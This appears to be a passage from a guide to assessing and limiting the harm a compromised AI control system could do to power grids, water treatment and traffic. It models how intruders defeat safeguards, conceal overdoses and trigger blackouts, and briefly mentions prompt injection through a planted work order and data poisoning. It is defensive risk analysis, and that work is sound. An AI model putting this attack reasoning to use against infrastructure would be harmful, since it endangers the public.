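In a near miss five weeks earlier, on 1 July, a cable from Belgium failed while carrying 1,000 MW. Demand, reserve and stored energy were all close to their 9 August levels. The formula gives 0.124 Hz per second, just under the generators' setting, though the stored-energy figures are too rough to make the third decimal place reliable. The frequency stayed above 49.5 Hz. On 9 August, an initial loss only 13% larger led to further failures and a power cut for more than a million customers, so harm clearly does not rise in proportion to the size of the disturbance.

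But the threshold was higher than the reserve. When losses reached 1,481 MW, against a reserve of 1,022 MW, the frequency still stopped falling before any automatic disconnection. According to UKERC's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?*, 49.5 Hz is not dangerously low, and the practical lower limit is 47.5 Hz. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by government, regulator and industry, adds that the power cut used only the first of the grid's nine stages of automatic disconnection.

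Safeguards can also deliver less than their nominal capacity. Of the fast-acting reserve that the ESO could check, 89% worked. *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the energy regulator Ofgem, found that automatic disconnection removed 892 MW of demand but reduced the load on the transmission grid by only 350 MW. About 550 MW of small generation was lost at the same moment, for reasons Ofgem could not fully explain. Ofgem estimates that at least 1,990 MW of generation was lost before that point. This is higher than the ESO's total, partly because Ofgem counts generators that had dropped out at 49 Hz.

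These findings lower the charger estimate. If only 89% of the 1,800 MW reserve works, and the fall in frequency disconnects 350 MW of small generators, the number of chargers needed to exhaust the reserve drops from 300,000 to about 209,000, roughly half the fleet. An assessor should therefore ask the grid operator for tested reserve figures and the settings of nearby generators.

*The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) describes a contrasting case from April 2023, when Sweden lost 2,130 MW against a design limit of 1,450 MW. Emergency imports and reserves kept the frequency at 49.3 Hz or above, and no automatic disconnection followed.

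Myrén and colleagues also used a small textbook grid, scaled to Sweden's size, to simulate attacks on devices that companies control remotely, such as batteries, heat pumps and car chargers. They cite an estimate that Sweden would have 1,747 MW of such devices in 2025. Adding 1,400 MW of demand, the size of a loss in 2011, pushed the simulated frequency below 49.5 Hz. An attacker would need to control 80% of the devices' total capacity to do this, which probably means breaking into several companies.

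In a smaller simulated attack, 1,000 MW of demand disappeared, but the frequency was within its normal range once reserves had absorbed 782 MW. Myrén and colleagues assumed that the reserves acted instantly, so the result is somewhat optimistic. It still supports the idea of a threshold, because the attack did little to the grid as a whole when reserves offset most of the lost demand.

### Chemical dosing at a water plant

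At a water plant, the danger depends less on the number of devices than on whether an intruder can get past the safeguards. Layers of protection analysis, a standard method in the process industries, estimates how often a fault will lead to an accident. The assessor multiplies the fault's yearly frequency by the chance that each protection layer fails.

Consider a fictional plant where an AI system sets the dose of sodium hydroxide, which makes water less corrosive to pipes but can burn people if there is too much of it. The plant has three safeguards against an overdose:

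- A limit in the controller's software caps the dose. It fails one time in 10.
- An alarm prompts an operator to stop the pump. It also fails one time in 10.
- A separate shut-off with its own sensor cuts power to the pump. It fails one time in 100.

If a fault calls for a dangerous dose once in ten years, the number of overdoses reaching customers each year is:

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.01=0.00001$$

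That is once in 100,000 years. Multiplying the chances is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, and an intruder who controls the plant's network can make them fail together. The dose limit and the alarm both run on that network, so one intrusion could raise the limit and silence the alarm. The table assumes one intrusion in 100 years.

| Starting event | Events per year | Chance of passing all safeguards | Overdoses per year | Multiplier |
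|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | |
| Intrusion that leaves the safeguards working | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 1.1 |
| Intrusion that defeats the dose limit and alarm | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 11 |
| Intrusion that defeats the shut-off as well | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1,001 |

The intrusion is one-tenth as common as the fault in every row, so the difference between a multiplier of 1.1 and one of 1,001 comes entirely from the safeguards the intrusion defeats. An assessor who treated it as just another fault would get 1.1 and wrongly conclude that attacks hardly matter.

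Many waterworks have no separate shut-off. Without one, faults would cause 0.001 overdoses a year and intrusions would cause 0.01. The multiplier would still be 11, but the plant would have 100 times as many overdoses, which is another reason to report the total.

The table also leaves out how long each overdose lasts. During an accidental overdose, the control-room screen still shows the true reading, so someone might notice within an hour. If the intruder has falsified the screen, the overdose could continue until a technician tests a sample by hand, perhaps six hours later. If harm grows with duration, the multiplier for an intrusion that defeats the dose limit and alarm rises from 11 to 61.

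In *Cyber LOPA*, Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020) worked through a similar problem for a chemical reactor that could overflow and kill people. They used a simulated reactor run by real industrial controllers, and the same assumed frequencies of 0.1 control-system faults and 0.01 attacks a year. The target was no more than one accident in a million years. To meet it, the ordinary method required the reactor's automatic shutdown to fail no more than once in every 113 times it was needed. Accounting for attacks on the shutdown system tightened that limit to once in 500.

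The dependence came from a data link between the control system and the shutdown system, which plants often install so that operators can see both sets of readings. An intruder could attack the shutdown system directly or reach it through the control system. In the same example, if a direct attack had more than about a 0.7% chance of success, no shutdown system would meet the target, however reliable its parts were. That limit depends on assumed probabilities, and Tantawy and colleagues say there is no agreed data for them. Whatever the exact limit, better sensors and valves don't help if an intruder can command the shutdown system to do nothing.

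### Triton and the last layer

The Triton attack of 2017 (Dragos calls it TRISIS) shows that an intruder who can defeat every safeguard is a realistic worst case. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how attackers got into the office network of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, moved to its control network, and then gained complete remote control of its safety controllers.

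The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that the attackers designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while it appeared to be operating normally. This would have defeated a safeguard and concealed the unsafe operation, two of the four ways an attack can raise the multiplier.

Nobody was hurt, because errors in the attackers' software caused a fault that led the safety system to shut the plant down twice. The FBI thinks people could have died and warns that attackers could design similar software for other makes of safety controller. After the second attack, in August, the intruders returned to collect information on how the plant had responded.

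Triton is one case, so it can't show how often attackers reach the last layer. It does rule out assuming that they never will, at least where the safety system shares a network with the controls. An assessor who is unsure can give the shut-off a probability of being defeated. If an intruder at the water plant has a 10% chance of disabling the shut-off, the expected number of overdoses from attacks is:

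$$0.01\times(0.1\times1+0.9\times0.01)\approx0.0011$$

The multiplier is then about 110. A new shut-off that had a tenth as many accidental failures would lower total overdoses by only 8%, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from intruders who disable it. Halving the intruder's chance of reaching the shut-off would cut the total by almost half. How the shut-off is wired therefore matters more for the next steps in design than how well it is made.

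### What AI adds to a hacked controller

Anyone who takes over a dosing controller can overdose the water, whether or not a model chose the dose. A reasonable objection is therefore that AI adds nothing to the danger, and that all these calculations describe the danger of hacked controllers in general. The Triton attack supports this objection, because the attackers could have caused a disaster at the plant without manipulating any AI.

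Testing the objection requires comparing the charger service with a hacked conventional system that does the same job. The conventional system in the table is a fixed nightly schedule that the company runs from the same servers.

| | Fixed schedule | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 2,400 MW | 2,400 MW |
| Attack through data alone | The clock | Prices, battery levels, drivers' habits and training data |
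| Noticing wrong behaviour | Any start outside the schedule is wrong | Start times change every night, so a wrong one can look normal |

The objection is right about reach, because an intruder who controls the servers can start every charger under either system. But if the alternative is a timer inside each charger with no remote connection, an intruder would have to tamper with chargers one home at a time. The extra reach then comes from the remote connection, but if the company would not have installed that connection without the AI service, the added risk belongs in the decision to buy the service.

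AI adds more risk where an attacker can influence the system through its data. A fixed schedule ignores electricity prices, so falsifying them would not affect it. Suppose forged orders would exhaust the reserve 0.01 times a year under either system, and false prices would do so another 0.002 times with the AI service. Attacks would then exhaust the reserve 20% more often with the AI service than with the schedule. That is a multiplier of 1.2, far smaller than 5.4.

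Even that 20% is not entirely due to machine learning, because a simple rule such as "charge when the price is below 10 cents" would also respond to false prices. A learned model is additionally exposed to data poisoning and adversarial examples. The simulated junction in Cologne is a clearer case of this added exposure, because the false queue reports that misled the learned controller would not have affected a fixed timer.

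Wrong behaviour is also harder to notice when the right behaviour keeps changing. At the water plant, a conventional controller might dose in proportion to the flow, so an engineer can calculate the right dose and set an alarm for any difference over 5%. If an AI system varies the dose by up to 20% for good reasons, that alarm will sound constantly and staff will raise its limit. An intruder could then keep the dose 15% too high for weeks without setting it off.

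This matters most for slow, moderate harm, such as gradual damage to equipment or a small overdose that continues for a long time. A dose ten times too high, or 400,000 chargers starting at once, would look wrong under any system. AI therefore adds least to the sudden disasters that most discussions focus on, unless it also gives the attacker more reach.

A fair comparison also has to count any accidents the AI prevents. Suppose the AI system at the water plant halves the number of dosing faults, from 0.1 to 0.05 a year. That prevents 0.000005 overdoses a year. If its supplier's remote connection also adds 0.001 intrusions a year that defeat the dose limit and alarm, those intrusions cause 0.00001 overdoses a year, twice as many as the AI prevents. The plant would be less safe than it was with the old controller, even though the AI causes fewer dosing faults.

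The objection holds where the AI and its conventional alternative have the same permissions, network and data, and the attacker takes over the computer or forges its commands. But it doesn't apply if installing AI gives an attacker new inputs to falsify, a new remote connection or a better place to hide. An assessor can check each of these points in the authority record and should claim no extra risk from AI where the AI and the alternative do not differ on them.

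### How much the guessed attack frequency matters

The frequency of attacks is the least certain number in all these calculations. For the charger company, 0.01 attacks a year gives a multiplier of 5.4. If the true figure were 0.002, which follows from a 1% yearly chance of a breach instead of 5%, the multiplier would be 1.9. At 0.1 attacks a year, it would be 45.

The next table does the same for the water plant, moving the frequency of intrusions up and down by a factor of ten.

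| Safeguards the intrusion defeats | Multiplier at 0.001 intrusions a year | At 0.01 | At 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Dose limit and alarm | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| Dose limit, alarm and shut-off | 101 | 1,001 | 10,001 |

The multipliers in this table are too uncertain to quote as measured facts, because a cautious assessor and a pessimistic one could reasonably differ a hundredfold. Tantawy and colleagues also found that small changes in other inputs can have large effects. In their reactor example, raising the chance of a successful direct attack by a tenth of a percentage point changed the required reliability by about 15% when that chance was low, and by around 80% near the point where no shutdown system could meet the target.

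Working backwards from what the operator can tolerate is often more useful. Suppose the water company accepts no more than one overdose in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. Faults already account for 0.00001 of that. If intruders can defeat the dose limit and alarm but not the shut-off, the plant meets its target as long as such intrusions happen less often than 0.009 times a year, or about once in 111 years. The guess of once in 100 years is so close to this limit that the assessor can't say whether the plant passes.

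If intruders can defeat the shut-off as well, the plant meets its target only if such intrusions happen less than once in about 11,000 years. No evidence could support that claim for a plant connected to the internet, so the plant fails at any frequency the assessor could justify. An engineer can also check whether an intruder can reach the shut-off by tracing its wiring and network connections, which is much easier than estimating how often intruders will try.

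## Work out who could be hurt

The calculations so far count events, such as an overdose or an exhausted reserve. To find out how many people an event could hurt, an assessor traces the steps from the AI system's wrong output to an injured person and notes how much time there is at each step for someone or something to stop the sequence.

A wrong output can hurt people directly, as when two cars collide because both had a green light. It can also hurt them by stopping a service they depend on. For example, a power cut can kill someone whose breathing machine runs out of battery. These two kinds of harm need separate estimates because direct harm usually comes fast and affects whoever is there, while harm from lost service builds up over hours or days and falls mostly on people who were already old or ill.

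### Time available and time needed

A safeguard breaks the chain only if it works faster than the harm develops:

$$\text{margin}=t_{\text{injury}}-(t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{respond}})$$

If the margin is negative, the safeguard won't help in that scenario, however reliable it is. An attacker who falsifies what a screen shows can delay people from noticing the problem, which can turn a comfortable margin negative without touching the safeguard.

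The table shows one chain of events, from the fictional charger company to a person who uses a ventilator at home. The four-hour battery life is an assumption, and an assessor should replace it with figures from local health services.

| Link | Time before the next link | What could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Forged orders start the chargers | Seconds | A limit inside each charger |
| The grid's frequency falls and automatic equipment cuts off whole districts | Seconds | Reserve power |
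| The ventilator switches to its battery | 4 hours | Restored power, a spare battery or a trip to hospital |
| The battery runs out | Minutes | A hand-operated breathing bag |

Only automatic equipment can act during the first two links, but the third leaves more time. If the family takes half an hour to react and an ambulance takes an hour, the margin is 2.5 hours. But the power cut also slows ambulances, and if this one takes three hours, the margin shrinks to 30 minutes. With an old battery that lasts two hours, the power runs out 1.5 hours before the ambulance arrives. The same power cut creates the need for the ambulance and delays it, so the ambulance is not an independent safeguard.

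### Collisions on roads and railways

If an attacker could give two crossing roads a green light together, drivers would have a second or two to react. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 35 metres to stop, assuming the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard. A driver who first sees the other car from 25 metres away will therefore probably hit it. No control room can respond that quickly, so the safeguard that matters is the hard-wired device that blocks conflicting greens. An assessor should check that each junction has one and that nobody can change its settings remotely.

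Dark signals are less dangerous than conflicting ones because drivers can see that something is wrong, though they still raise the risk of accidents.

At 160 km/h, a train with typical braking takes about a minute and 1.4 kilometres to stop, which is often farther than the driver can see. Railways therefore rely on interlocking, a separate system that prevents a signal from clearing if the route conflicts with another train's. An AI system that only reorders trains has to send its requests through the interlocking, so its mistakes should cause delays rather than collisions. Delays can still hurt people, for example when passengers leave a hot, stranded train and walk along the track.

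### When a whole fleet stops

One cause can stop vehicles across a city, as happened with driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car would sometimes also ask remote staff to confirm its decision. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a burst, and some cars waited in the street for an answer.

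It is sensible for one car to ask for confirmation at a dark junction, but when a whole fleet does so, a queue forms as soon as requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If 30 requests arrive each minute and staff clear 20, 300 cars are waiting after half an hour. These figures are invented, because Waymo declined to tell a city hearing how many remote operators it has for each car. The chargers' response to losing contact with their servers has the same flaw.

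*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with a state regulator, gives the fullest account. Waymo had 829 cars in the outage area, and they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The cars resumed driving by themselves after 96% of these stops, which leaves up to 64 stops where someone had to fetch the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals in its summary of the hearing. The summary also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to be the number of stops, not cars.

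The clearest risk of injury came from delays to the emergency services. A stalled Waymo delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes, and the filing does not report the patient's outcome. Firefighters on their way to the burning substation had to move another car. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city received about 40% more emergency calls than average that day. The city's emergency management director, quoted by Fortune (2026), said responders were "becoming a default roadside assistance for these vehicles".

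Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but this did not clear the streets, and the city received most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. The city warns that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

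Waymo then updated its software to give cars more information about power cuts. On 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck again in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), some ran out of power and needed towing, and nobody reported injuries. An update that helps cars handle traffic lights without power may not help them in a traffic jam.

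The most serious robotaxi stoppage of 2026 was probably in Wuhan, China, on 31 March. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Li and Woo (2026) reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* that at least 100 cars run by Apollo Go, a Baidu service, stopped in the road. Fewer cars were involved than in Waymo's San Francisco outage, but some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but some people were afraid to step out into fast traffic.

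Police reported no injuries in Wuhan, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of cars that other drivers had hit from behind. Zhu Xichan, a professor Wang interviewed, thinks the cars probably lost contact with Baidu's central system. A Chinese column, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), states this as fact and adds that the lost link triggered a "minimal risk" response, stopping on the spot. Stopping is reasonable on a quiet street but can cause a collision on an elevated ring road. The column also describes a draft national standard that would require a car to handle a lost link safely by itself.

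Baidu had not published a cause when it resumed limited service in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). There is no public evidence that an attacker caused any of these stoppages. But if a lost link can stop a fleet, an attacker could stop one by blocking the link, without altering the driving software, and could choose an evening when ambulances are busy.

### Wrong doses and lost pressure in water systems

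A chemical overdose leaves more time than a conflicting signal because treated water usually passes through a storage tank. Suppose the tank at the fictional water plant holds four hours' supply and mixes completely. The excess chemical leaving the tank, as a share of the excess entering it, is:

$$1-e^{-t/4}$$

Here *t* is the number of hours since the overdose began. The share is 22% after one hour, when staff might notice an accidental overdose, and 78% after six hours, when a hand test might reveal a concealed one. Concealing the overdose therefore makes the water leaving the plant much more harmful and lets more of it out.

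Water already in the pipes can still reach people after the pump is stopped. The plant has to warn them before they drink it or wash in it, and those nearest the plant have the least time. Home dialysis patients need a separate warning because their treatment uses large volumes of tap water.

Harm from too little disinfectant develops more slowly. People may fall ill days after drinking the water, and doctors may take longer still to connect the cases. That leaves plenty of time to respond, but the plant will have no obvious sign of a problem unless it tests the water independently.

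A loss of water pressure harms people mainly by disrupting their water service. Storage tanks may keep water flowing for several hours after the pumps stop. As pressure then falls, hydrants may supply too little water for firefighters, and dirty water can seep into leaking pipes. Upper floors lose water first. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* reports that New York's 2003 blackout disrupted both lifts and the pumps that supply buildings of more than six floors. A frail person on the tenth floor could lose running water and, without a lift, be unable to fetch any.

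### How power cuts kill

People who rely on medical equipment at home are among those a power cut can harm most directly. Hospitals are better protected because they normally have batteries and standby generators. Their patients are in danger if a generator fails to start or runs out of fuel, and running out becomes more likely the longer the outage lasts. Hospitals may also need to find powered beds for people whose ventilators or oxygen machines have stopped at home.

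The risk of carbon monoxide poisoning depends on how people respond to the outage. A generator or fuel-burning heater run indoors can fill a room with this odourless gas, and the whole household may lose consciousness before anyone recognises the danger. The risk grows when people stop expecting the power to return soon and turn to such equipment.

Cold takes longer. A house without heating cools roughly according to:

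$$T(t)=T_{\text{out}}+(20-T_{\text{out}})\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

*T* is the indoor temperature, which starts at 20 °C, and *τ* is a time in hours that is longer for better-insulated houses. The assumed outdoor temperature in the table is −5 °C, and the assumed *τ* is 24 hours for a draughty house and 100 hours for a well-insulated one. The calculation ignores the heat people give off.

| Time without heating | Draughty house | Well-insulated house |
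|---|---|---|
| One hour | 19 °C | 20 °C |
| Twelve hours | 10 °C | 17 °C |
| Three days | −4 °C | 7 °C |

The draughty house falls below 12 °C after about nine hours and the insulated one after about 39. A gas boiler may not help, since most need electricity for their pumps and controls.

Heat can also harm people when fans and air conditioning stop, but the evidence is mixed. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage in the Tokyo metropolitan area* found that the outage had little effect on deaths and did not measurably change the link between temperature and mortality.

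### Counting deaths from three blackouts

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal for about ten hours. *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the emergency medical services, notes that the Spanish grid company ruled out cyberterrorism the next day and that a government report later identified a technical cause.

Officials attributed eight deaths to the 2025 Iberian blackout, seven of them in Spain. Four involved carbon monoxide or fires from makeshift sources of heat, light or power. Two studies instead estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without a blackout. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used a statistical model trained on deaths from 2010 to 2024 that accounted for temperature, holidays and the COVID-19 pandemic. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during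 the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's official mortality monitor.

| Blackout | Deaths officially attributed | Estimated excess deaths | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, April 2025 (Konstantinoudis and Riou) | 7 | 167 over three days | 28 to 300 |
| Spain, April 2025 (García-García and colleagues) | 7 | 147 over three days | −35 to 330 |
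| Portugal, April 2025 (Konstantinoudis and Riou) | 1 | 6 over three days | −65 to 73 |
| Texas, February 2021 | 246 | About 700 in one week | 426 to 978 |

The Texas figures come from the state health department, which counted 246 deaths, and from a 2021 BuzzFeed News analysis of all deaths in the week of the storm. Both include deaths from other effects of the winter storm, such as icy roads and people being caught outdoors, so neither is a count of deaths from the power cuts alone.

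The August 2003 blackout led to about 90 excess deaths in New York, a 28% rise, according to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, which summarises an earlier study. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and other deaths by 25%. Possible reasons include slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and the strain of climbing stairs.

Official counts are lower than excess-death estimates because someone has to link each death to the outage. That is easy when a generator has filled a flat with carbon monoxide, but much harder when an 88-year-old woman dies of heart failure two days after her carer could not reach her. An excess-death estimate includes her, but it can also include unrelated deaths from that week. An official count is therefore closer to a minimum, while an excess-death estimate is closer to the full toll but less certain.

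The Spanish estimates suggest that the blackout caused extra deaths but don't prove it. Deaths were close to normal on the day of the blackout and rose over the next two days, which could reflect either delayed harm or late recording. García-García and colleagues compared the three-day excess with the excess in periods starting on 161 other dates. It was larger in 11 of those periods, so chance remains a plausible explanation, and their range also includes zero. Konstantinoudis and Riou's range excludes zero, but they describe their 167 excess deaths as a 2.4% rise, when 167 would be a 4.8% rise on the monitor's expected total of 3,483.

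The estimate also depends on how many days are counted. Over a full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimate for Spain falls to 72 excess deaths, with a range from −202 to 319. Some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than otherwise, which raises the count at first and lowers it later. Counting more days also adds random variation that can hide a real effect.

### A casualty range for the charger company

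Suppose an attack on the fictional charger service exhausts the grid's reserve on a cold winter evening, and automatic equipment cuts off power to two million people. That is similar in scale to Britain's 2019 power cut. The table gives estimates for deaths only, because the blackout studies mostly measure deaths. There would probably be more non-fatal injuries than deaths.

| Outage | Low | Middle | High |
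|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Twelve hours | 0 | 7 | 22 |
| Three days | 17 | 50 | 145 |

The one-hour figures are judgements. They assume that one person in 10,000, or 200 people, depends on a machine at every moment, and that two of them (1%) have a dead battery. If each of those two has a one in ten chance of dying, the expected toll is 0.2 deaths. The high figure assumes both die.

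For a twelve-hour outage, the low figure is zero excess deaths, which fits the Portuguese data. The middle figure is based on Spain's rate of 3.7 deaths per million (167 deaths among roughly 45 million people), and the high figure on New York's rate of 11 per million (90 deaths among eight million people). New York's outage lasted longer than twelve hours, but the charger scenario adds winter cold.

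The three-day figures use the following assumptions:

- Low: about 50 of the two million people would normally die each day, and deaths rise by 11% for three days. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite that rise from a typhoon-related blackout in Tokyo.
- Middle: the death rate matches that of the Texas storm, about 700 among 29 million residents, or 24 per million.
- High: all the excess deaths in Texas were among the third of residents assumed to have lost power, which triples the rate.

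Deaths in Florida nursing homes provide a rough check on this range. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations Among Florida Nursing Home Residents After Hurricane Irma* found that residents of homes that lost power after the 2017 hurricane were about 25% more likely to die within seven days than residents of homes that kept it. A 25% rise for a week among the two million people would mean about 88 extra deaths, which is within the range, though nursing home residents are far frailer than the general population.

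In the middle estimates, an outage twelve times as long causes 35 times as many deaths, and making that outage six times longer multiplies deaths by another seven. The steep rise therefore comes within the first half-day, probably between four and twelve hours, as batteries run out, draughty homes turn cold and people start generators. The exact timing is uncertain because neither Spanish study had local records of when power returned. After the steep rise, deaths might level off in mild weather, but in severe cold they would keep rising on the second day as well-insulated homes also cool.

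Most power cuts of this kind would be short, but the long ones matter more. If 90% of them last an hour, 9% last twelve hours and 1% last three days, the expected toll per power cut is:

$$0.9\times0.2+0.09\times7+0.01\times50\approx1.3\ \text{deaths}$$

The two longer cases make up one in ten power cuts but account for 86% of the expected deaths. An assessor should therefore ask what could stop engineers from restoring power quickly. For example, altered charger software could make a district's chargers start drawing power again as soon as engineers reconnect the district, causing another shortage.

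Older people would probably bear most of the harm, though the studies differ on which of them are most affected. Konstantinoudis and Riou found the largest excess among women aged 85 and over, García-García and colleagues among people aged 65 to 84, and the New York study among those aged 65 to 74. Most of the victims may not be customers of the charger company, because automatic equipment disconnects whole districts whether or not anyone there owns an electric car, so the company's customer list is little use for finding the people at risk. The assessor needs the grid operator's list of districts that lose power first, and the local health service's count of people in them who depend on powered equipment.

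## Limit what a compromised system can do

Designing for an assumed breach means expecting that an attacker will eventually control the AI system, and limiting the most harm that attacker's commands could do. The design choices below are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, starting with those that work whatever the attacker commands and ending with those that depend on a person or device detecting the problem in time.

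### Take away the authority to act

An intruder who completely controls an AI system still cannot use it to operate equipment if the system cannot send commands to that equipment. Engineers usually ensure this by running the AI on a separate computer that receives data from the control network but cannot send anything back. A data diode, a link that can physically carry signals in only one direction, enforces this without relying on software.

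In joint guidance published in December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security agency and seven other agencies favour having the control network push out the data the AI needs, so that the AI has no standing connection that an attacker could follow back to the equipment. Where AI controls equipment, they want a human in the loop and failsafe mechanisms that return the process to conventional automation or manual control. They also want operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's output must become before they switch back.

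The agencies oppose letting language models make safety decisions because the models can invent plausible but false information. This problem will matter less if models become more accurate. Prompt injection is a more lasting reason, because even a very accurate model might follow an instruction an attacker planted in a work order.

An advisory system can still mislead staff, and it may not stay separate from the equipment. An engineer tired of retyping set points may add a connection that lets the AI send them directly, or a supplier may ask for remote access to maintain the model. Comparing the network with the authority record after each change should reveal such connections.

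The main objection to advisory-only AI is that it gives up the speed operators want and many of the benefits that come with it. A person who spent ten seconds approving the order to each of the fictional company's 400,000 chargers would need 46 days without a break to approve one night's charging. Keeping the AI advisory could even lead to deaths if it would have prevented accidents that slower human control does not.

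That objection is strong for processes that change within seconds, and the agencies allow for it by asking operators to limit, rather than ban, AI control without a human in the loop. It is weaker for maintenance planning and other decisions that can wait a few minutes for a person. Even the charger company could have a member of staff approve one plan a night, setting how much power the whole fleet may draw in each half-hour, and let the AI choose which cars to charge. But this helps only if something outside the AI's own servers enforces the plan.

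The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify how much authority is too much, so each operator has to decide based on the harm its own system could do.

### Keep the automatic shutdown separate

An automatic shutdown protects people from an intruder only if the intruder cannot reach it. Physical separation gives the shutdown its own sensor, controller, wiring and power switch. Logical separation means no account, network connection or engineering tool for the control system works on the shutdown. A plant needs both, because separate wiring achieves little if the same laptop and password can reprogram either system.

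At the fictional water plant, keeping intruders away from the shut-off cuts overdoses from about one in 100 years to about one in 9,000.

Keeping the safety shutdown separate from the plant's networks requires a second set of instruments and regular testing, and it is less convenient because staff can no longer adjust the shutdown from their desks. Operators usually want the safety system's readings on their main screen, and a one-way link can supply them without giving an intruder a way in. Having a safety system is not enough if intruders can reach it, as they did through a plant's networks in the Triton attack.

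An intruder can also trigger a shutdown on purpose by pushing the process past its limit. Losing a day's production is usually better than an accident, but some services have no safe way to stop. An electricity grid, for example, can only disconnect some of its customers, which engineers call load shedding.

A preset response of this kind may not suit a deliberate attack. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (Tackett, Francis and colleagues, 2025) simulated attackers who linked distant parts of a small test grid so that disturbances grew instead of dying away. Disconnecting the same group of customers stopped one attack and made another worse. Disconnecting a single group restored stability in only 599 of 2,561 test cases.

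Tackett and colleagues trained a model to predict which disconnections would help. When it classed one as safe, it was right 95% of the time, though it missed about a third of the safe options. Using it would bring a trained model back into the protection system, and an attacker could try to mislead it. The simulation also assumes that most of the breakers still respond to the grid operator's commands, so it is important to keep them separate from the AI.

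### Put limits in equipment the AI cannot change

If an AI system needs to control a process, other equipment can limit how far and how fast the system can change it. The best limits are physical. For example, a water plant's dosing pump can be too small to deliver a dangerous dose, whatever command it receives.

A software limit can work if the AI's log-in and network give no access to the device that enforces it. The dose limit at the fictional water plant does not meet this condition because an attacker can raise it after a single intrusion into the network.

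Limits on single commands also don't prevent slow harm, such as a dose that stays 20% too high for weeks because the plant allows the AI that much variation. If a separate device capped the average excess over any seven days at 5%, it would intervene within two days.

Every limit reduces performance somewhat, so it has to leave room for the most demanding day of legitimate operation. A small pump may not keep up when the river water turns unusually acidic, and staff who reach a limit too often will ask someone to raise it. Limits on individual devices also don't prevent harm caused by many devices acting together.

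### Let a simple controller take over

In runtime assurance, an AI or other complex controller runs the process, and a monitor switches control to a much simpler controller if the process gets too close to a limit. Engineers verify in advance that the simple controller can keep the process safe from that point, so they don't have to prove anything about the AI.

The monitor has to act early enough for the simple controller to succeed:

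$$x_{\text{switch}}=x_{\text{limit}}-r_{\max}\,(t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{stop}})$$

Suppose a tank overflows at 5 metres, and the water rises by at most 5 cm a minute with the inlet valve fully open. If the monitor takes one minute to react and the valve takes five minutes to close, the water could rise another 30 cm, so the monitor should take over at 4.7 metres.

This limit takes engineering work and means the AI can never use the top 30 cm of the tank. But it keeps the tank in service, which a shutdown would not.

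The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are correct. If engineers forgot a second inlet that doubles the rate of rise, the tank could overflow even though everything worked as designed. The monitor also needs its own level sensor, because an attacker who falsifies a shared one can make a full tank look half empty. For a process as complicated as a national grid, engineers may be unable to verify a simple controller for every condition.

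### Divide control between independent systems

If an operator splits its equipment equally between two independent systems, an intruder who takes over one controls only half the equipment. The operator pays for two systems and two security teams, and loses some coordination. Two charging platforms that follow the same electricity prices might also schedule charging for the same cheap hour, causing a surge in demand without an attack.

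Dividing control also gives attackers more targets. If each of the two platforms has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance that at least one is breached is almost 10%. Dividing control is therefore worthwhile only if losing half the equipment does much less than half the harm of losing all of it, as when the grid's reserve can cover the loss of half the chargers but not all of them.

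The two platforms also have to be independent. If they are, the chance that both are breached in the same year is 0.25%. If both use a supplier whose systems give access to each, and that supplier has a 1% yearly chance of a breach, the chance rises to about 1.25%. Most of the risk then comes from the supplier, so adding a third platform that uses the same supplier would help very little.

### Provide a fallback

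Every AI system needs a fallback, but a fallback is the weakest of these measures because harm may have begun before anyone uses it. CISA advises operators to plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and to ask suppliers whether the operator can switch off AI features and run the product without a constant internet connection.

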